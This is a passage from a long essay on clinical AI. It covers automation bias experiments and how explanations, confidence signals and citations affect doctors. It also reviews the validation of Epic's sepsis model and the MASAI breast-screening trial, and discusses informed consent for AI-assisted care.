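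The group with the errors scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Only three of its six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT with occasional errors is better than no ChatGPT.

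### Can explanations expose a bad model?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians know when to follow an AI. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. With AI, half saw only its predictions, and the other half also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray.

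The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps marked signs of low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood the map would have had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

| | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
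| Accurate model, with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The heat maps didn't help clinicians correct for the biased models. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey, which is hard for hospital staff who don't specialise in reading X-rays. Heat maps of good networks also often fail to highlight the relevant part of the image, so someone who has seen many of them may not treat a strange one as a warning.

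DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, but as developers they had time to alter the images and test each suspicion, which a doctor can't do while diagnosing a patient.

### Insight or persuasion?

Several experiments have compared AI advice with and without explanations. In each one, the average result was at least slightly better with them.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a network to name the features dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and to mark where it found them (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues used an improved version and tracked where the dermatologists looked (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025).

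*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* tested radiologists searching for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. The figures for melanoma and lung lesions are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

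| Task | AI without explanation | AI with explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Lung lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% | Yes |
| Brain MRI | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |

Some of the 2.8-point gain in the 2025 melanoma study may come from having a second look, because the dermatologists first diagnosed the images without explanations and then diagnosed the same images with them. The lung study avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. Both groups detected 90.4% of diseased cases, so the gain in the group with explanations seems to have come from raising fewer false alarms.

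Average accuracy also can't show that explanations make doctors more selective about when to follow the AI. If an AI is more accurate than the doctor, anything that makes her agree with it more often, even a friendly logo, will tend to raise her average accuracy, but it will do harm when the AI is wrong. To tell whether explanations help doctors judge the advice or just persuade them to follow it, researchers have to report results for correct and wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* can't make this comparison because all the advice in the study was correct.

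When researchers separate correct AI advice from wrong advice, explanations often seem to persuade clinicians more than they help them judge the advice. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of a fictitious AI called ChestAId. Its advice was correct for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

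When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also followed the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. Boxes may still be the better choice for an AI that is usually right, but they didn't help physicians notice when it was wrong. Physicians found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the difference.

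The results of the 2024 melanoma experiment look similar. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but barely changed their accuracy. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often overall. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this increase wasn't statistically significant.

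Greater trust is a poor sign that an explanation works, although many studies measure it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Greater trust would help patients only if the systems deserved more trust than clinicians had been giving them.

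Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their estimates were off by an average of 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with an AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when the AI also showed similar parts of images from its training data. The improvement from adding those image parts could be due to chance, and some participants got worse.

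The sonographers who said the explanations helped them were mostly the ones who improved, so they seem to have been aware of the effect. Neither age nor experience predicted who would improve, though with only ten people, the study could easily have missed a connection. Still, these results are a reason for hospitals to let clinicians switch explanations off.

### Explanations written by language models

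Written explanations might help more than boxes and heat maps, because a doctor can check each step against what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

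Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of five gave no significant benefit. The next table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's first choice. The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong.

| What they saw | Agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
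|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The list of differential diagnoses did the most harm, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes. It does seem to help more than the list does, but radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The main difference was that they agreed more often with correct diagnoses. They still agreed with correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning was faulty, so they may not have been relying on the reasoning very much.

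Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, though it remained so in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Step-by-step reasoning is probably the best of these formats, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes doctors better at spotting errors.

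Citations should be easier to check than reasoning, because the doctor can read the source. In the CORA experiment, doctors rated whether each source supported the system's answer, and their ratings were closely related to what they did next:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
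| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer from CORA when no citation seemed to support it, but they usually gave up their own correct answer when one did. Citations were still useful on balance, because CORA's answers were right much more often when a source supported them.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused this. Everyone saw citations, and a doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to think they supported its answer. The questions on which a source appeared to support a wrong answer may also have been harder. Even so, hospitals should check whether a chatbot's sources support its claims, because a doctor who finds a source that seems relevant has an understandable reason to stop looking.

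### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score bears more directly than an explanation on whether a doctor should follow the AI, because it gives her a reason to defer in some cases and resist in others. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested reducing automation bias by showing the probability of each output. This can only help if the probabilities are well calibrated and doctors pay attention to them.

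Explanations often don't help clinicians know when to follow the AI. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians' trust was practically identical whether the system reported high or low certainty, at 6.95 and 6.96. In the ChestAId experiment, the AI's stated confidence had no detectable effect on the physicians' own confidence. Ignoring it was sensible in that case because the researchers had picked the percentages at random.

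More conspicuous signals seem to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

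This is one of the most promising results, because the signal specifically targeted wrong advice and left physicians to decide what to do about it. But the plausible range for the effect is 1.4 to 13.9 points, and it is unclear which part of the package helped. The experimenters also planted the errors. Other models may easily catch a planted error but miss a mistake that they would all make, and showing physicians a green light in that case could be worse than showing them no light.

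### Asking the doctor first

If a radiologist records her opinion before she sees the AI's, the AI can't influence what she notices in the scan. She can also see when she and the AI disagree, whereas otherwise she might never have realised that she would have chosen differently.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop a doctor from changing a correct one. The CORA doctors all committed first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Committing first may also make doctors less responsive to useful advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on decision support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. In Everett's trial, AI helped whether it came before or after the doctor's own assessment, so a hospital can probably choose the order on other grounds.

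Recording doctors' opinions before they see the AI's output lets a hospital see what the AI changes. Without that record, the hospital can't distinguish a doctor who had already reached the AI's conclusion from one who adopted it.

### Training doctors, and having the AI criticise

The physicians in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. Training alone is therefore not enough, but it may still help, which the trial couldn't test because it had no untrained group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had AI training.

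Practice with a particular system's mistakes may matter more than general lessons about AI errors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which would lead almost anyone to stop checking. A hospital could instead start new users on old scans, including some that the system typically gets wrong, and give them immediate feedback. It would need to test whether the effect lasts.

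An AI could also criticise a doctor's diagnosis instead of recommending one. If a doctor has written "pneumonia", the AI might point out that the patient has no fever and suggest heart failure as a possibility. The doctor would have to reach her own diagnosis first, and she could check the objection against the patient's record. This approach has much less evidence behind it than the others. An AI that objects to everything will produce so many false alarms that doctors ignore it, and a plausible but wrong objection may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The traffic-light trial tested a related idea, since other models were in effect criticising ChatGPT's advice.

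### From written cases to the clinic

Most of these experiments used selected images or short written cases, with no patients at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

The error rates are also unrealistically high, because researchers plant enough errors to measure how participants respond. They planted 12 in 40 mammograms, two in eight chest X-rays and three in six written cases. If a real system is wrong in 2% of cases, automation bias will harm far fewer patients than these experiments might suggest. But a doctor who has seen 200 correct results since the last mistake may be less alert than a participant who saw a mistake ten minutes ago.

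Doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or repeat a test, which should help them recognise bad advice, but they are also busier. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure didn't follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth. Over months of use, a doctor may learn where a system fails or simply get used to agreeing with it, and experiments that last an hour can't show which happens.

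Evidence from real care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying from a chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some reassurance that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's suggestions wholesale, but one would expect the same results if they had ignored it.

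Hospitals can collect better evidence themselves. For a sample of cases, a hospital could record the doctor's first opinion, the AI's output and the doctor's final diagnosis, and compare all three with the confirmed diagnosis. It should count missed disease and false alarms separately, because missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. After a few hundred disagreements between doctors and the AI, the hospital would know how often its doctors were right to overrule the AI. It could then switch the explanations on for half of the doctors to see whether that rate improves.

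## What evidence should a system show before clinicians rely on it?

A hospital that is about to switch on a new system has no results of its own yet, so it has to judge the system by evidence that other people have gathered. That evidence can come from six steps, listed here roughly in the order in which developers and researchers take them:

| Step | What it involves | What it can show | What it can't show |
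|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Testing on records kept out of training, from the same hospitals | The model has done more than memorise its training cases | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Testing on patients from other places or periods | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether it copes with live data, where entries are late or missing |
| Silent trial | Running it on current patients without showing clinicians the output | Its accuracy and number of alerts in this hospital | How clinicians will respond |
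| Comparison with clinicians | Giving the system and clinicians the same cases | Which is more accurate at that task | Whether clinicians do better with the system's help |
| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Assigning patients or clinics by chance to care with or without it | Whether using it changes what happens to patients | Whether the effect will last or occur elsewhere |
| Monitoring in use | Continuing to compare its output with confirmed diagnoses | Whether its performance is slipping | Whether patients would be better off without it |

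New drugs go through a similar process, called clinical translation. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) argues that clinical translation justifies belief in a drug because the process is reliable. It argues that the same reasoning can support a form of reliabilism for machine learning, compatible with existing forms such as computational reliabilism.

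Success on the early steps often doesn't lead to better care. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* mentions a randomised trial of software that interpreted recordings of babies' heartbeats during labour. The software made no difference to outcomes for mothers or babies. *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper about cancer nursing, cites a review of 86 randomised trials of AI from 2018 to 2023. Nearly half found no improvement in patient outcomes, even though the systems performed well technically.

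Claims that AI beats doctors usually come from the fourth step. Genin and Grote (2021) complain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that these studies typically used only about four experts, who had to judge an image without the patient's history or any other tests. In 2017 one group reported that an AI system had an advantage in diagnosing childhood cataracts, but in a randomised trial two years later, the AI was less accurate than senior consultants.

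### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, released a sepsis score in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation in 2021. They checked its alerts during about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
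| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. Raising alerts in a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model was only slightly better than chance.

Even a correct alert doesn't help if the doctor is already treating the patient. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic's model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert. Sixty percent of the patients it missed still got timely antibiotics.

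Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that didn't matter much to patients.

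The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which doctors could have read if Epic had published it. They might have noticed that it used antibiotics as a predictor, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

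| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Most alerts were still false. Hospitals also can't copy each other's alert thresholds, because catching 60% of cases meant alerting at a score of 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan.

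These figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when counting patients, but 0.62 when counting individual predictions. When counting predictions, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist can use the patient-level figure, but the prediction-level figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alert.

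The 2026 test also had a problem that a silent trial would have avoided. Clinicians could see the new model's alerts, and the researchers defined suspected infection by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient who didn't need them, the alert could count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

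### The MASAI trial

Researchers tested AI for breast screening in Sweden much more thoroughly. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10.

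The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because finding harmless cancers can't improve it. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

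| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the 1.20 limit, so AI-supported screening passed. But the range includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result when it announces "fewer missed cancer cases", since the difference could easily be due to chance. The finding that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% is better supported.

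The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. It would have risen to 78% even if both groups had had the same rate of interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms, in which case treating them could only do harm.

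The expert panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds could help show whether the benefit is real. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group in the next round.

MASAI tested Transpara together with the radiologists and the rule that set how many of them read each scan. A hospital that buys Transpara but uses a different rule can't assume it will get the same results. Still, Swedish health authorities can now compare two ways of running a screening programme, whereas American hospitals adopted Epic's first model before they had good evidence that its alerts were accurate.

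### What average accuracy hides

A system can do well on average but badly for some groups of patients. The first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The second model also did worse at specialist centres, and Wong and colleagues think it probably predicts infections that begin in hospital less well. They found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity, so a hospital that checked only those groups would have missed the problem.

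One clinic will rarely have enough cases to find gaps in accuracy between groups of patients, so clinics need to pool their results. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year will see about 80 cancers, perhaps eight of them in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. If the software found 90% of cancers in other women but only 70% in this group, the difference would be one or two extra missed cancers a year.

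Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because the patients or their treatment have changed. The University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses were getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, point out that the model may have become less accurate for this new mix of patients. However, more patients were also severely ill, so even accurate alerts could have overwhelmed the nurses.

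A new scanner can cause a sudden change too. Suppose software normally flags 64 of the 800 mammograms a clinic takes each month, but flags 96 in the month after a new scanner arrives. Chance would typically move the number by only about eight, so the clinic should investigate at once. Counting flags doesn't show whether the extra ones are false, but it can reveal a change within a month, whereas missed cancers can take two years to be discovered.

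Evidence for one version of a system may not apply to the next. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares this with version 2.1 on past mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Although it did better on average, it was no better at flagging interval cancers, which come to light only after a normal screening result. The figures for these were 44.5% and 45.0%.

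### Uncertainty and declining to answer

A system that warned clinicians when it was likely to be wrong would do less harm in all these situations. One way to do this is to show a calibrated probability. Developers can also train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Another method, conformal prediction, produces a list of possible diagnoses that gets longer when the system is less sure:

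1. Developers take, say, 1,000 patients with known diagnoses whom the network has never seen.
2. They record the probability it gives to each patient's correct diagnosis.
3. They find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach. Say it is 15%.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

About 90% of these lists will include the correct diagnosis, as long as new patients resemble the original 1,000. This holds even for a bad network, which will produce longer lists. But the 90% is an average, so the lists could omit the correct diagnosis much more often for a small group, such as patients with cataracts.

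Software can also decline to answer. Researchers can check whether it declines the right cases by looking at the answers it would have given. Suppose a system answers for 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 3% of them wrong. If 20% of its answers for the other 200 would have been wrong, it is good at recognising hard cases. If only 3% would have been wrong, its choice of which cases to decline was no better than random.

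The software also needs a separate check that each image is of the right kind and quality, because rejecting low-confidence results is not enough to catch unsuitable images. The formula at the end of a network produces probabilities whatever the image shows, so a photograph of a shoe could get a confident diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

When a system declines to give a result, it can delay care, and accuracy figures often leave these cases out. When Google tested its eye software in 11 Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, and those patients had to come back another day. Epic's second sepsis model gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score, and the researchers excluded them. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% of all cases.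 Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but a hospital should know both numbers.

### Can randomised trials of AI be trusted?

Genin and Grote accept that random assignment is the best way to measure a treatment's average effect, but they argue that trials of AI can still go wrong after researchers assign the patients. When they wrote, researchers had completed only seven trials in real clinics, most of them in China and with eight clinicians or fewer.

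In a trial with few clinicians, the results can depend on which of them get the AI. If researchers randomly divide three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors will end up in the same group. Genin and Grote would instead have each doctor use the AI for a random selection of her own patients, so that researchers can compare her performance with and without it.

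Doctors may also try harder because they are competing with a machine. In a 2020 trial of software that finds polyps during colonoscopies, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the comparison group a fake AI that highlighted bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that the fake alerts sabotage the comparison group and may put patients at risk. They suggest having a person generate the alerts in one group, or giving everyone AI but varying how much it helps.

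Short trials mostly cover the period when a system is new. Doctors may later learn its weaknesses, start to ignore it or rely on it too much. Many trials also measure diagnostic accuracy instead of patients' health. The polyp software mainly found more small polyps, and doctors disagree about whether removing these prevents cancer.

MASAI avoided several of these problems. It recruited women for 20 months, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off, and it measured interval cancers. But radiologists must have noticed whether they were seeing an AI score, so competition or complacency could still have affected the results.

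Comparing each doctor with herself, as Genin and Grote propose, can hide some of the AI's benefit, because a doctor who learns from the AI may also do better with the patients she treats without it. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole clinics or hospitals to work with or without the AI, a design that *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* recommends for AI that supports a team. They then need enough sites for the differences between them to even out.

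Another objection is that trials are too slow. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a model may be out of date by the end of a trial, and that even the definition of the disease can change, as it did for sepsis in 2016. Its example is Epic's sepsis model, which came out two years after that change. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*, however, says that only well-designed randomised trials in realistic conditions can justify deploying influential AI assistants. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that evidence should be a continuing assessment of uncertainty and risk, but still treats trials as foundational.

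I think whether a system needs a trial depends mostly on what it replaces. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read the scans of most women in the AI group, and no test on old scans could have shown that this was safe. Software that only marks areas for a radiologist to examine can reasonably start with external validation and a silent trial, followed by a check that radiologists do better with it than without it. After an update, a hospital could run old scans through both versions and ask for a new trial only if the results differ in ways that might change patients' care.

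### What a useful fact sheet contains

Clinicians don't have time to read all these studies, so they need a short fact sheet. Epic's model came with one, but its AUC was misleading because it depended on Epic's definition of sepsis. A fact sheet should therefore say exactly what the system predicts and give results at the threshold the hospital actually uses. Wong and colleagues' results are detailed enough to fill one in for the second Epic model at Michigan:

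| What a clinician needs to know | Epic sepsis model, version 2, at Michigan |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Warning of sepsis in adults in the emergency department or on a ward |
| What counts as sepsis? | Suspected infection with new organ dysfunction |
| Who was it tested on? | 32,642 hospital visits, November 2024 to March 2025, after local tuning |
| How many cases does it catch? | 60% at a score of 14, not counting patients who got no usable score in time |
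| How often is a flagged patient ill? | About one time in eight |
| How early is the warning? | Typically 7 hours before the patient meets the criteria |
| When is there no usable score? | In the first hour, if there is no blood count |
| Where is it probably weaker? | Infections that begin in hospital |
| What is still unknown? | Whether it reduces deaths |

The sheet should also list who monitors the system, when it last changed and whom to tell about a suspected error. But it can't explain an individual result. The radiology paper *Beyond the algorithm* cites work by Marey and colleagues suggesting that clinicians often also want to know the system's confidence, its rationale and the factors that mattered in the case.

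### What makers publish

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) looked for such information about 14 radiology products on sale in Europe. They asked 55 questions about each product's purpose, development, ethics, testing and limits, and gave one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

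The makers of all 14 products specified the software's inputs and outputs, at least in part. But they published nothing about the training data for seven products and no test results for four. They named the manufacturers of the scanners that had produced the training images for only two products. No maker published an analysis of how certain its software's predictions were, or explained how it would monitor the software for bias.

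The scores are only a rough guide. One researcher did the scoring, spent at most ten minutes on each company's website and ignored studies without a company co-author. All questions counted equally, and a full answer earned a point even if it was wrong. Hospitals and regulators may have received information that the public didn't. But a doctor looking for the same facts probably wouldn't search longer. The law didn't require companies to publish most of these facts.

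### What users ask for

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked users to define the requirements themselves. They held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel that included clinicians, patients, software developers and medical students. Participants first described their concerns freely, then ranked possible requirements and rated how much transparency they would need in five situations. They repeated the ratings after a short briefing on explanation methods, asked lawyers questions and finally voted on concrete proposals.

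The top requirement was being able to request human review of an automated decision, which 84% called essential. Explaining the factors behind the decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence followed, at 68% each. Fehr and colleagues had found that there was no public information about training data for half the products in their audit, and no public analysis of confidence for any of them.

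Participants wanted more transparency when more was at stake. On a scale of 1 to 10, the minimum they would accept rose from about 6.5 for a public information tool to over 7.7 for one that influences treatment. The rise was fairly small, and they wanted a lot of transparency even from a chatbot. A briefing of at most 20 minutes barely changed their answers.

The panel had 20 to 29 volunteers per session at one hospital, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer their method, rather than their numbers, for others to reuse. What people say they need may also differ from what helps them. Human review was the most popular safeguard, but it only protects patients if the reviewer can spot the AI's mistakes, which clinicians in experiments often failed to do. The participants also rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. Without a record of this kind,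 a hospital would struggle to tell later whether the AI had helped.

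## What should patients be told, and what may they refuse?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer who has to choose between surgery and active surveillance, in which doctors watch the tumour and treat it only if it gets worse. His doctor recommends surgery and explains the operation at length, including the risks of erectile dysfunction and incontinence. She doesn't mention that software recommended surgery after analysing his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his record. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent.

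Informed consent is a patient's free agreement to an intervention after a doctor has explained its purpose, risks and alternatives. US states differ on how much the doctor must disclose. Some require what a reasonable doctor would disclose, while others require what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision, which lawyers call "material" information. A patient who sues usually also has to show that the missing information would have changed the decision and that the treatment did harm.

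These rules suit operations better than the tools used to make a diagnosis. Doctors ask patients' permission for a biopsy or a course of drugs, but not to look something up in a textbook or show an X-ray to a colleague. Some US states limit informed consent law to surgery. Yet a diagnosis can determine the treatment that follows. The man knows the risks of the operation, but he may not need it if the software was wrong about his tumour.

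### Is there a duty to mention AI?

Cohen concluded that US law generally didn't make doctors liable for failing to tell patients that AI had helped them form a recommendation. Courts had dealt with similar questions before, such as whether surgeons must reveal their inexperience, a financial interest, or the fact that someone else will operate. From these cases Cohen identified a few situations in which a court might require disclosure:

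- The patient asks whether AI was involved.
- The system is especially opaque.
- It has an outsized role in the final decision.
- The hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve patients' health.

Cohen wasn't confident that courts would go even that far, and some states have since passed disclosure statutes. But the first and last situations call for honesty whatever the law requires. A doctor who used AI and denies it when a patient asks is lying, and a patient has an interest in knowing that a recommendation was partly motivated by money.

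Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no general moral duty to disclose AI decision support. Disclosure may still be a good idea, but a doctor who doesn't mention the software does nothing wrong. Hatherley rejects four arguments for a duty:

1. AI can harm patients, so they should decide whether to accept the risk.
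2. Patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can't use if they don't know about it.
3. The information is material to their decisions.
4. Hidden AI threatens their autonomy and their part in shared decisions.

In reply to the first argument, Hatherley says that if software works badly in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer, who could later use the patient's agreement as an excuse. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own biases.

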